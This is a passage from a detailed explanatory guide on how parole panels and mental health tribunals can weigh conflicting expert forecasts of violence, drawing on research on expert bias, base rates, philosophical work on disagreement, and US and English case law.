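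Two experts can even agree on the score but disagree about what it means. To turn a score on the Static-99R, the revised Static-99, into a rate of reoffending, an evaluator compares the offender with a group of past offenders, and some groups reoffended much more than others. Caroline Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts about this choice of group in a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Experts who worked for the prosecution were far more likely to favour the high-risk group, which gives a higher rate of reoffending for the same score. The panel should ask both experts for the rate in each group and why they prefer one.

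Evaluators also disagree about diagnosis. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Less than 20% Total Agreement between Independent Evaluators* describes research in which independent evaluators agreed fully on the diagnosis in fewer than one case in five. A panel may not need to resolve such a dispute. The Parole Board warns its members that personality disorder diagnoses are often unreliable, and suggests asking instead which traits the prisoner shows and how they affect his risk.

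### Allegiance to the hiring side

In real cases, prosecution experts tend to score offenders higher than defence experts do. Working for one side may change experts' judgements, or lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two explanations and reported it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

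Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99 in return for some paid work afterwards. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 came back about three weeks later to score case files at $100 per file. A lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes and told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same files from real sex offenders' cases, and only four guessed that the job was a deception.

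On each of the three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence experts did. The largest difference between the groups on either instrument was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual conventions. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert to imitate a courtroom contest. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap of that size and direction less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter a great deal because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 as the mark of a psychopath.

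The shift was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* noted this contrast, which gives panels a reason to examine the subjective items most closely.

The experiment is limited because the experts worked from paper files, interviewed nobody, and scored instruments without giving an opinion on release. Murrie also stressed, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert showed the bias. The effect could be larger or smaller in practice, since real experts spend far longer than 15 minutes with the lawyers who hire them but also expect the other side to cross-examine them.

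Asking an expert whether the fee influenced them is unlikely to help. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their results, the participants tended to think other kinds of expert were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, for example, and older experts suspected younger ones. Guarnera and her co-authors likewise concluded that looking inward for one's own biases does not work and may make things worse.

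A more promising remedy is to have someone rescore the instrument without knowing who hired the original experts. In a similar exercise, two independent raters used case files to rescore 44 offenders whose prosecution and defence scores had conflicted. Their scores matched each other closely but matched neither side's well. A court that chose the more convincing expert might therefore have relied on a poor score whichever side it picked.

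An English parole panel should not assume that experts will divide according to which side instructed them. The pool of registered psychologists is small, and the Parole Board says that a number of them write reports for both the prison service and prisoners. In both *Weldon* and the Worboys case, psychologists instructed by opposite sides agreed with each other. However, an unfavourable report commissioned by a prisoner may never reach the panel, which can invite him to disclose it but cannot order him to unless he intends to rely on it.

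Treating a prisoner can also make an evaluator less objective. In 2006 an official review of the case of Anthony Rice, who had murdered a woman while on licence, recommended that someone independent of a prisoner's treatment should assess his risk at key points in the sentence. The Parole Board follows this recommendation for assessments in prison. It makes an exception for hospitals, where the whole clinical team usually discusses and agrees the assessment, though it advises caution about small units with few staff.

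### Whether they assumed the same supervision

A forecast of what someone will do after release depends on the conditions of release. An evaluator might put a patient's risk at 8% if he lives in a staffed hostel and a nurse watches him take his medication, and at 30% if he lives alone and nobody checks that he takes it. A second evaluator who reports only the 30% figure does not contradict the first.

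This matters most when the choice is between conditional release and unconditional discharge. A clinician could consistently have thought that Franklin Foster, the Connecticut acquittee, was safe under his existing supervision but dangerous without it. The decision-maker should send every evaluator the same written release plan and ask them to estimate the risk assuming the authorities carry it out, and then how much the estimate would rise if the plan broke down. If the evaluators still differ, they may be disagreeing about whether the hostel or the medication would work, and the community supervisor may know more about that than they do.

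### Whether they meant the same thing by "low risk"

"Low risk" can mean low compared with other prisoners or with the general public, and it can refer to how likely an offence is or how bad it would be. In the Worboys case, the psychologists called him a low risk, while the local public protection meeting rated him a high risk of harm. Both labels could be right if the first described how likely he was to offend and the second how serious the harm would be.

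Even evaluators who use a word in the same sense may apply it at different levels of risk. Guarnera and her co-authors described evaluators whose personal thresholds consistently push their opinions in one direction, especially in ambiguous cases. If one psychologist stopped saying "low" at 5% and another at 20%, they would describe a 10% risk in different words even though they agreed on the probability.

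The panel can remedy this by asking each evaluator for a number or a range, along with the kind of harm and the period it covers. Some evaluators will rightly refuse because their method does not produce a probability and a figure would look more precise than it is. The panel can then ask them to describe the scenario they fear, how soon it could happen, and whether they would expect it in one such case in five or one in fifty.

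### Joint statements and questioning side by side

The Parole Board's guidance treats conflicting reports as common. Often one is by a prison service psychologist and the other by a psychologist the prisoner has commissioned. The guidance suggests that a joint report from both may be useful. One psychologist takes the lead, but the two must discuss and agree the contents, which they can usually do by telephone. The report should be a concise overview, and a table showing where they agree and differ may be enough.

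Panels should not order a joint report automatically. They must first receive and consider the individual reports, and then give reasons for wanting a joint one. It may be unnecessary if the reports already make clear why the evaluators differ, or if a psychologist or psychiatrist on the panel can explain the discrepancy. Skipping the joint report saves time, but if the specialist member explains the difference only to colleagues in private, neither evaluator can point out a mistake. According to the guidance, the panel can often explore the disagreement at the oral hearing.

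When specialist reports conflict, a panel may also consider asking for another one. The Board is wary of doing this too readily. A typical risk assessment takes at least five days' work and can delay the case significantly, so a panel should ask for one only if the result is likely to change its mind about whether the prisoner can progress. A third opinion won't help much if the first two evaluators read different files, since the new evaluator will have to choose a file as well.

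Some courts hear conflicting experts together, a practice called concurrent evidence. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time. The experts can respond directly to each other, and the judge can ask both the same question within a minute instead of hearing their answers a day apart. The practice works best after a joint statement, which gives the judge a list of points to cover.

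Written joint statements suit disputes over facts, scores and assumptions, which the experts can check between themselves. Questioning the experts together is more useful for differences of judgment, such as how well a year of good behaviour in a locked ward predicts behaviour outside it. With either method, the more confident expert may talk the other round, so a panel should ask anyone who changes position what persuaded them. A newly discovered document is a much better reason to change than a wish to reach agreement.

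### Whether a split predicts trouble

If the evaluators still disagree after all these checks, the decision-maker may learn something about the person from the disagreement. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini studied how Hawaii's judges ruled when evaluators' opinions were split, and what happened to the acquittees those judges released.

Judges usually followed the majority of evaluators on fitness to stand trial. They disagreed with the majority more often on sanity, and most often on conditional release. There, they tended to keep the patient in hospital even when most evaluators thought he was ready for release. They granted conditional release to 43 of the 62 patients.

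The researchers followed those 43 patients for up to three years. Of the patients whom all three evaluators had considered ready, 34.5% returned to hospital, compared with 71.4% of those on whom the evaluators had disagreed. The first rate was about average for people on conditional release in Hawaii, so the gap reflects a high rate among patients with split opinions rather than an especially low rate among those approved unanimously.

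These percentages come from very few people. They are consistent with 10 of the 29 patients with unanimous approval having gone back, and 10 of the 14 with split opinions. If three fewer patients in the second group had gone back, its rate would have been 50%.

A return to hospital also doesn't mean that the patient hurt anyone. He may go back because his symptoms have returned and his supervisors have noticed in time, which is how conditional release is meant to work. Supervisors may also have watched more closely and acted sooner when they knew the evaluators had disagreed. The results give a judge some reason to treat disagreement as a warning and plan closer supervision, but they are weak evidence for refusing release.

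### The checks in the running example

In the hypothetical hospital case, A's 5% and B's 10% are both below the 15% release threshold, so the difference between them hardly matters. The tribunal should spend its time on the gap between these two estimates and C's 40%.

The tribunal should start by showing A and B the records of the recent incident and finding out whether C has read the earlier report on which A and B relied. If C hasn't, the tribunal should send it. The tribunal should also check the report itself. If it predates the incident, or relies on the patient's account of something that the hospital's records contradict, A's and B's estimates may share the same flaw. Their agreement would then add little to the evidence in the report, and the tribunal will have to allow for this when it combines the estimates.

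All three evaluators estimated the risk of serious violence over two years, so the time period does not explain their disagreement. The tribunal still needs to ask what each evaluator counted as serious, what supervision they assumed, and how they scored any instrument they used. If C assumed that the patient would live alone and A assumed a staffed hostel, their estimates could differ less once both work from the same plan.

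Suppose A and B read the incident records and raise their estimates to 25% and 30%. All three estimates are then above the threshold, and the tribunal no longer has to choose between them. Or C might learn that the patient was defending himself and lower the estimate to 12%, which would put all three below the threshold.

A and B might instead read everything and keep their estimates because they consider the incident a brief scuffle over a television. If C still sees it as a sign that the patient's old pattern of violence has returned, the evaluators genuinely disagree about what the incident means. The tribunal can ask all three about this together. If they cannot settle it, the tribunal must decide whether it has a good reason to give any of them less weight.

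## Good and bad grounds for giving an evaluator less weight

Suppose A, B and C have compared their records and assumptions and still estimate the risk at 5%, 10% and 40%, because they disagree about what the recent incident means. To give one of them less weight, the tribunal needs a reason other than preferring a different answer.

That reason can matter a lot, because decision-makers seem to rely heavily on evaluators. In interviews published in 2018 with eight Parole Board members, 11 psychologists and ten prisoners serving indeterminate sentences, the Board members valued psychological reports highly. One said he attached "quite a lot of weight" to them, and asked why the Board would otherwise bother with them. Prisoners thought psychologists had too much power, and one believed their reports were the deciding factor. Eight Board members are a small sample, and people may describe their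 own habits wrongly. R. A. Forde's doctoral research on life-sentence prisoners, *Risk Assessment in Parole Decisions* (2014), suggested that panels' decisions most closely matched the recommendations of offender managers.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five things that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' opinions of the two rivals (including their credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records. He assumed that the layperson has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust the ones he has. This assumption fits a judge sitting alone better than a parole panel that includes a psychologist.

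Laypeople find it hard to judge experts by their arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts are in a position to know whether it is true, and *exoteric* if laypeople can tell too. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric statements, so a layperson can seldom check them step by step. He may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and take this as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman thinks this inference is reasonable but delicate, because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is. A quick, fluent manner is an even weaker sign, especially in court, where lawyers will pay for witnesses who have it.

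Reports on dangerousness are easier to check than most expert evidence because laypeople can verify much of their content. A tribunal needs no training to find out whether the patient hit someone in March or how many similar incidents the ward recorded last year, though it does need some to judge what such an incident implies about the patient's risk over the next two years.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the disputed issue yourself and assessing the reliability of the experts. It describes the first approach as extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them a significant advantage, and says this is why Goldman and his successors chose the second. A tribunal cannot rely on the second approach alone, because it is legally expected to reach its own view of the risk.

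Counting heads is tempting when A and B favour release and C does not. Goldman used probability theory to show when a second expert's agreement adds anything. Let H be the claim that the patient's risk is below the threshold. Learning that A believes H should raise the tribunal's confidence in H according to this ratio:

P(A believes H | H is true) ÷ P(A believes H | H is false)

If B agrees, the tribunal multiplies that ratio by another:

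P(B believes H | A believes H and H is true) ÷ P(B believes H | A believes H and H is false)

Suppose evaluator A would favour release for 80% of patients who are below the risk threshold and 40% of those who are above it. A is then twice as likely to favour release if the patient is below the threshold, so a tribunal that started out 50% confident that the patient is below it should move to about 67%. If evaluator B is equally accurate, works independently and also favours release, the tribunal's confidence should rise to 80%. But if B goes along with A 90% of the time, whether A is right or wrong, B's agreement is equally likely either way and adds nothing. The same can happen if A and B both took their view from an earlier report.

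Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field so often follow the same third expert. Thomas Kelly reports in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* Hartry Field's point that if you know two people will respond to the evidence in the same way, you should treat their agreement as one piece of evidence, even if neither influenced the other. Two evaluators who learned the same method from the same trainer may come close to being such a pair.

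Parole reports can be less independent than they look. Psychologists in England frequently have an earlier deadline than other report writers, so that the others can read their assessments before writing their own reports. One psychologist interviewed for the 2018 research put the gap at four weeks. If the offender manager then agrees with the psychologist, the panel should ask what the offender manager thought before he or she read the psychologist's report.

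Credentials help to exclude unqualified people, but A, B and C probably all have them. Goldman also cites Robyn Dawes's *House of Cards* (1994) as a devastating critique of the mental health professions, which casts doubt on their expertise despite their credentials. Seniority may not help much either. Some prisoners in the 2018 interviews resented being assessed by trainees, yet two of them named the same trainee as someone who understood them and whom they could trust. An evaluator whom prisoners trust may learn things that a more senior colleague does not, though their trust doesn't show that the trainee's forecasts were accurate.

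Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman thinks a layperson is justified in trusting an expert who has no motive to distort the truth more than one who has a clear motive, if the two are otherwise equal. He cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

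A fee from one side can bias an evaluator too, but if both sides hired their experts, the tribunal can't decide whom to trust from the fee alone. A bias that affects the whole profession is harder to detect. The 2018 interviews contained some evidence that the weight of responsibility made psychologists more cautious. If this caution affects all three evaluators, it is no reason to discount C in particular.

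Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right has proved her expertise even to people who could not make them.

### Why evaluators rarely have a track record

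Forecasts of dangerousness often never face this test, because nobody finds out what a detained patient would have done outside.

Suppose C has called 100 patients dangerous over the years, and 60 of them would have harmed nobody. If tribunals kept 95 of the 100 in hospital, C's predictions can be checked only for the other five. Those five are probably not typical, since the tribunals must have seen something in their favour. A, who usually supports release, has a much longer record that can be checked, so more of A's mistakes are known. A tribunal that counted known mistakes would tend to favour C for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

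The record of released patients is also imperfect, because good supervision may prevent violence that an evaluator correctly foresaw, and the police never learn about some violence.

An evaluator's record may be too short to show whether she is *well calibrated*, even if it matches her forecasts exactly. She is well calibrated if about 10% of the people she rates at 10% go on to be violent, about 40% of those she rates at 40%, and so on. Suppose 20 patients whom A rated at 10% have left hospital and two have been violent, exactly as A forecast. If the true risk for such patients were 20%, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that two or fewer of the 20 would be violent. So this record would not rule out that the true risk is twice A's estimate.

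To measure accuracy properly, researchers need a large group of people whom the authorities released even though experts thought them dangerous. Such groups are rare because they usually exist only when a court orders their release.

### What happened after the Baxstrom ruling

After Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence ended, New York kept him in a secure hospital without the hearing on dangerousness that it gave other patients. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held this unconstitutional in *Baxstrom v. Herold*. The ruling led to the mass transfer of patients that Steadman and Cocozza studied.

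Few of the patients had to return to a secure hospital, and only about 20% assaulted anyone within four years, in hospital or outside. Steadman also followed 121 patients who later lived in the community. Over an average of about two and a half years, courts convicted nine of them of a crime, and only one of a violent crime.

These figures are still a poor test of individual evaluators. New York had treated the whole class of patients as dangerous, and psychiatrists had not made a fresh forecast for each patient before the transfer. Many were also middle-aged by then, and people generally become less violent with age.

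Cocozza and Steadman ran a more direct test in *The Failure of Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerousness* (1976). They followed 257 New York defendants whom courts had found unfit to stand trial. Psychiatrists had examined all of them and predicted that about 60% would be dangerous. After release, those predicted to be dangerous were no more likely than the others to be rearrested for a violent offence (14% compared with 16%).

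### What a "high risk" label means

Many evaluators now use structured instruments, which do better than the psychiatrists in that study. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Seena Fazel and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries. In the typical sample that tested a tool for predicting violence, 41% of people classed as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, and 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

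Most people with the higher-risk label did not go on to commit a violent offence, but that is not a good reason to ignore the label. A 41% risk is far above the 15% threshold in the running example, and a tribunal that dismissed the label on that ground would in effect be using a threshold of 50%. About 9% of people with the low-risk label did offend violently, which is below 15% but might be more than "minimal" under the English parole test.

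The meaning of the label also depends on how common violence is in the group. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people who will be violent and 30% of those who will not.

| Group of 1,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who will be violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 will be violent | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 50 will be violent | 35 | 285 | 11% |

The tool works equally well in both groups, but the people it flags in the second group are much less likely to reoffend. An evaluator who reports a "high" score should therefore be able to say how often people with that score reoffend in a group like the patient's. If she cannot, the tribunal has a reason to discount the label, though not the facts behind the score. Fazel and his colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools alone to decide whom to detain or release.

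### Barefoot v. Estelle and the claim of certainty

In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the US Supreme Court left disputed forecasts for the jury to weigh in the death penalty case of Thomas Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984. One psychiatrist, James Grigson, had told the jury there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance that Barefoot would commit further violence. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that two out of three such predictions were wrong, an error rate that Justice Blackmun relied on. The majority answered that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, only that they were wrong most of the time.

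Psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness can be informative even if two out of three are wrong, provided the usual rate of serious violence is much lower than one in three. Such a prediction could be decisive in a release hearing with a threshold of 15%. Grigson's testimony was flawed because he claimed certainty when his own profession's figures supported a probability of about a third at best.

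The jury was in a poor position to notice this. Confidence can impress people who have no figures to compare it with, and a juror cannot collect an expert's track record. Other psychiatrists could judge Grigson's methods, but the American Psychiatric Association did not expel him until 1995, partly because he claimed to predict violence with complete certainty. Before it decides, a parole panel can ask how often such forecasts come true.

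### The independence principle

When a tribunal has no track record to go on, it may be tempted to judge the evaluators by how closely their assessments match its own view of the case. Philosophers disagree about whether this is legitimate.

David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends the *independence principle*. Under this principle, when you decide how far another person's opinion should change your own, you must assess their reliability without relying on the reasoning that led to your view. Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that your belief is true, so anyone who denies it is wrong.

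In his main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Even most opponents of the principle agree that the first friend should become much less confident in $43.

The principle doesn't always require such modesty. Suppose the first friend has checked the sum repeatedly, on paper and with a calculator, and the second says she has done the same but still gets $45. Honest mistakes are now so unlikely that something odd must have happened. The first friend knows that he isn't joking or pretending to check, but he cannot be as sure about her. The principle allows him to favour his own answer for this reason, because the reason doesn't depend on which answer he reached.

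Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar view by considering repeated disagreements. Suppose you and an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you could be 70% sure that you were right each time you disagreed, you would eventually become extremely confident that you were the better judge, which Elga considers absurd.

A parole panel could easily mistake a cautious psychologist's disagreement for error. If it lowers its rating of her each time she disagrees with it, it may regard her as unreliable after 20 cases, even though it never learned how most of those prisoners would have behaved.

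Elga's alternative is to ask how likely you would have thought you were to be right if, before working through the issue, you had known the circumstances of the disagreement. These might include how tired each person was or how absurd the other answer seems. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have expected in advance that an answer that looked absurd to you was probably wrong.

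The principle also doesn't always require people to meet halfway. According to a passage quoted in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, you should compromise to the extent that an independent assessment gives you strong reason to think the other person is equally likely to have read the evidence correctly. If C had skimmed the file in ten minutes, the tribunal would have no such reason.

### Kelly's reply

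Kelly thinks that weighing people by their general reliability can leave out the evidence itself. Suppose two equally able people study the same file, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. If both move to 50%, the result depends only on their opinions, not on what the file supports.

On Kelly's *Total Evidence View*, a reasonable conclusion depends on both the evidence and people's opinions about it. If two thermometers disagree and you cannot inspect them for faults, you should give their readings equal weight. But people who have compared their reasons can see how each of them reached their answer. If one person's reasons are plainly inadequate, the other may give that person's opinion less weight.

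Even someone who has reasoned correctly should take disagreement into account. Kelly imagines a mathematician who shows a valid proof to several colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. They are wrong, but she should still become less sure of the proof, because she knows that she can make mistakes.

Someone who reasons badly may also believe that he has found the flaw in the other person's argument. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel exactly the same, but denies that this makes them equally good. That seems right, though it doesn't help a tribunal tell whether its own reasoning is good.

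Christensen and Kelly are closer on this question than they first appear, at least for tribunals. Christensen argues that another person's conclusion is a useful check on your reasoning, but the mere fact that you reached your own conclusion is not. An outsider can use both people's conclusions as checks, so Christensen agrees with Kelly that an outsider who sees the file and the conflicting estimates of 20% and 80% should end up below 50%, because the file supports the lower figure.

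A tribunal that has not yet taken sides is in the outsider's position. But Christensen assumes that the outsider does not regard the other two as so much more expert that she should defer to them about the file. A tribunal that includes a psychiatrist meets this condition more easily than a judge sitting alone. Either can meet it more easily when deciding what happened on the ward than when deciding what the incident predicts.

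### What the two views permit the tribunal to do about C

Suppose the tribunal has read all three reports and the incident records. It agrees with A that the incident was a brief scuffle over a television, and it would put the risk at about 10%.

Under the independence principle, the tribunal may not discount C because 40% seems too high or because C read the incident differently. It may ask how long C spent with the patient, whether C knows this type of patient well, and whether C scored the instrument correctly. If the answers don't favor either A or C, the tribunal should treat the two evaluators as equally likely to be right about the incident.

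Kelly would let the tribunal go further and examine how C reasoned from the incident to 40%. Suppose C argues that any violence on the ward shows the old pattern returning, but the records contain two similar scuffles in years when the patient was otherwise settled. The tribunal may count that weakness against C. It must still give some weight to the fact that a competent evaluator read the same records and was worried.

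The choice between these views could decide the case. If the tribunal averaged its own 10% with C's 40%, it would get 25% and refuse release. Neither Christensen nor Elga says it must always average in this way. If it instead gave C's estimate a weight of 10% and its own 90%, it would get 13% and could release the patient.

Some critics of the independence principle have proposed an exception for trick questions. If you nearly fell for a trick that is easy to miss, you can use this as evidence that an equally able person did fall for it. Suppose the ward's form lists everyone present at an incident as "involved", and the tribunal at first took this to mean that the patient had thrown a punch. The tribunal has a reason to suspect that C made the same mistake, and it should ask whether C did.

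The principle is also ambiguous. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning. If it means an episode, a tribunal could set aside its first impression, work through the records again a week later and use the result against C. If it means a type, the second attempt would not count as independent, because the tribunal would be reasoning in the same way as before.

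Kelly's view suits a tribunal better, since the law expects it to examine the evidence for itself. But Christensen and Elga identify a real danger, which the tribunal can guard against with two checks. First, it should be able to point to the faulty step in C's reasoning and explain the fault to someone with no view about the patient. Second, it should ask whether it would have made the same complaint about A. For example, the complaint that C is too pessimistic fails both checks, but the complaint that C overlooked two earlier scuffles that led to nothing passes them.

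A panel should be more hesitant to discount evaluators when all of them disagree with it, just as a mathematician should be more hesitant about her proof when all her colleagues reject it. Every evaluator disagreed with the *Weldon* panel, but it relied mainly on the prisoner's conduct after earlier releases, which a panel can judge well for itself.

### A working list of grounds

The following grounds can justify giving an evaluator less weight. Most affect only part of a report, so the decision-maker should discount only that part.

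| Good ground | What would show it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | The evaluator has not read an important document and cannot or will not reconsider after receiving it | Discount the conclusions that depend on it |
| Wrong instrument | Researchers designed or tested the tool for a different group or a different kind of harm | Set aside the score but keep the other findings |
| Undisclosed interest | The evaluator concealed a payment, a relationship or a stake in the outcome | Discount the report, especially on matters of judgment |
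| Poor calibration | People with similar ratings from this evaluator offended much more or less often than forecast, or the evaluator claims a certainty that no method supports | Discount the figure, even if the evaluator ranks people in roughly the right order |
| Borrowed opinion | The evaluator adopted someone else's view without testing it | Treat the two opinions as one |

Several common complaints do not justify it:

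- **The evaluator is outnumbered.** The majority may all have relied on the same source.
- **The opinion is inconvenient.** It may delay the hearing, require an expensive release plan or attract bad publicity, but none of this affects whether it is correct.
- **The evaluator is more cautious than the others.** The release threshold already reflects how much caution the law requires. For the same reason, being more optimistic is not a ground either.
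- **The evaluator disagrees with the panel.** The panel needs to find a fault that it can describe without assuming its own answer.
- **The evaluator sounds unsure.** Forecasting violence is uncertain, and a hesitant expert may be better calibrated than one who claims to be 100% sure.

So far, the tribunal has no good ground for discounting C, who is only outnumbered and more cautious. It has a better reason to give less weight to the agreement between A and B, because both relied on the same earlier report. If the tribunal still doubts the 40% estimate, it needs to check whether C's own findings support that figure.

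## Rejecting a conclusion that the expert's own findings do not support

An honest, qualified and thorough evaluator can still write a report whose facts do not support its final opinion. Courts in England and the United States allow a decision-maker to accept the facts and reject the opinion, even if every expert in the case shares it. Appeal courts rarely interfere when a judge or panel does this, which makes the power easy to misuse.

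### Findings, inference and conclusion

An expert's inference is the reasoning that leads from the findings to the conclusion. Evaluators often leave it unstated. Suppose C, whose 40% estimate is far above the other two in the running example, has revised the report to mention two earlier scuffles and now states the findings, the inference and the conclusion.

| Part of C's report | Content | How the tribunal can check it |
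|---|---|---|
| Findings | The patient recently fought briefly over a television. Two similar scuffles in earlier years led to nothing. He takes his medication. About 12% of people with his score on a structured instrument commit serious violence within two years. | Read the ward records and the scoring sheet |
| Inference | Any violence on the ward means that his old pattern is returning | Ask C for the evidence, and compare it with what followed the earlier scuffles |
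| Conclusion | The risk is 40% | Ask how C got from 12% to 40% |

The tribunal can accept all the findings and still doubt the 40% estimate. The instrument alone gives 12%, so the rest of the estimate depends on the inference, and C's own finding about the earlier scuffles counts against that inference.

American lawyers call this kind of problem an *analytical gap*, after the US Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *General Electric v. Joiner*. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he had worked on. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses and on studies of exposed workers, including one that found no grounds for linking the workers' lung cancer to the plant. The Court held that the trial judge could exclude this testimony, because a judge need not take an expert's word that the data support the opinion, and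 may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

*Joiner* was about admissibility, but its reasoning is just as useful for deciding weight. A tribunal that has already admitted the report can ask the expert to explain the gap between the findings and the conclusion. If the expert can't, the tribunal can reject the conclusion and keep the findings.

A conclusion can be true even if the reasoning given for it has a gap. C could be right about the 40% but have explained the reasons badly, just as outside reviewers sometimes accept an AI developer's conclusion about risk while rejecting part of its argument. A tribunal that sets aside the 40% has one less reason to believe that figure, but no new reason to believe 12%.

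### Disagreeing with every expert

Wilkey (1977), in *United States of America v. Lewis C. Ecker, II*, considered how far a judge may go against unanimous experts. Lewis Ecker had raped and murdered a young Senate aide in Washington in 1967, and a court had found him not guilty by reason of insanity. In August 1973 his hospital proposed that he continue to live there but attend vocational classes outside and, in stages, visit his parents. Three psychiatrists called by the defence and a psychologist called by the government all supported the plan. The trial judge, John Lewis Smith, refused it.

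Smith found that Ecker still had a chronic illness that included sexual sadism. Psychological tests in 1971, 1972 and 1974 had shown a fantasy life about as intense as when he arrived. In 1974 hospital staff had reprimanded him for seeking out female patients and touching one improperly. The plan also had the same weak controls as an earlier one that Smith had rejected.

Ecker argued on appeal that the judge had to approve the plan if the evidence gave the hospital a reasonable basis for it. Wilkey disagreed. Courts defer to a hospital on internal matters, such as the choice of treatment, but a judge must decide afresh whether a patient will be dangerous outside the hospital.

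Much of the evidence for refusing release came from clinicians. Dr Shapiro described Ecker's fantasies as "a dangerous and potentially psychically disruptive force", though he thought Ecker had enough self-control to keep his distance from them. The psychiatrist who wrote the release plan conceded that Ecker might react violently under stress but considered it unlikely. Smith accepted their description of the illness but was not convinced that Ecker's self-control would hold. Doctors had also thought Ecker ready for life in the community before, and he committed the murder little more than two years after that release.

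An earlier team's mistake is evidence about the patient, because it means that he has previously looked well to professionals and then killed someone. It is only weak evidence about the present evaluators' ability.

Judge Wright, dissenting, objected that Smith's findings did not support Smith's conclusion. Nobody disputed that Ecker was ill or that he had fantasies, and Wright thought the two incidents in 1974 were exceedingly minor. Only the doubt about Ecker's ability to deal with his fantasies had much to do with danger, and Smith had not explained why it was serious enough to rule out even a limited release. The witnesses expected any deterioration to be slow, and staff could notice it when Ecker returned to the hospital every afternoon. Smith also had not said which stricter conditions he had considered. Wright's argument is persuasive for the daytime classes, but unsupervised visits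 home are harder to defend.

The majority accepted one limit on the power, quoting an earlier opinion in which Judge Bazelon wrote that a judge may not substitute his own opinions for uncontradicted expert testimony. In Bazelon's view, the experts establish the patient's condition and how he is likely to behave, and the judge decides whether those facts meet the legal standard. Wilkey added that the judge may use other evidence, such as the hospital file.

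This division of labour is not entirely clear-cut, because predicting how someone will behave is very close to deciding whether he is dangerous. It works best when the dispute is about how much risk the law tolerates, or when the judge can find the relevant facts in the record. It offers little guidance to a judge who simply expects the patient to behave worse than the experts predict.

English parole panels must also make their own risk assessments, as the Parole Board's ruling in *Weldon* confirmed. The panel in that case accepted most of the professionals' favourable findings, including that the prisoner had completed treatment programmes, had behaved well since his latest recall and would have a robust supervision plan. But it did not accept their inference that he had been stable for long enough.

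The prisoner's history gave the panel good grounds for that. He had been released four times on this sentence and had returned to prison after about two months, two years, five months and one month. He had behaved well in prison before those releases too, so his good conduct in custody was a poor guide to how he would behave outside.

However, the panel refused release because it doubted his ability to control himself, even though it accepted that the external controls in the supervision plan would probably be sufficient to manage his risk. If the controls were sufficient, his self-control should have mattered less. The panel may have meant that the plan was as good as it could be but would still depend on his cooperation, which would have been a stronger reason for refusing release.

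### Opinions that rest on a mistake

The easiest opinion to set aside is one that depends on a factual error. In *State of Wisconsin v. Thomas Wenk* (Curley, 2001), the patient was a 76-year-old man whom a court had committed in 1978 for sexual offences involving an 11-year-old boy and for trying to entice a child. He was addicted to inhaling toluene, a paint thinner, and was under its influence when he offended. He lived in the community on conditional release from 1985 until 1990, when his probation agent discovered that he was using drugs again and had contacted his ex-wife.

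Three experts recommended conditional release in 2000. The prosecutor told the court that he was not sure he had proved that Wenk was still dangerous. The trial judge nevertheless refused release, because Wenk had relapsed the last time he was free and could easily do so again. Curley upheld the refusal and went through the three opinions in turn:

- Dr Chapman wrote that Wenk had reported no temptation to inhale during his earlier release. The records showed that he had lost that release partly because of his addiction.
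- Dr Smail relied partly on Wenk's own statement that he had no concerns about reoffending or using inhalants again. His history gave little support for such confidence.
- Dr Palermo knew about the relapse and recommended release under conditions, but his report did not specify any.

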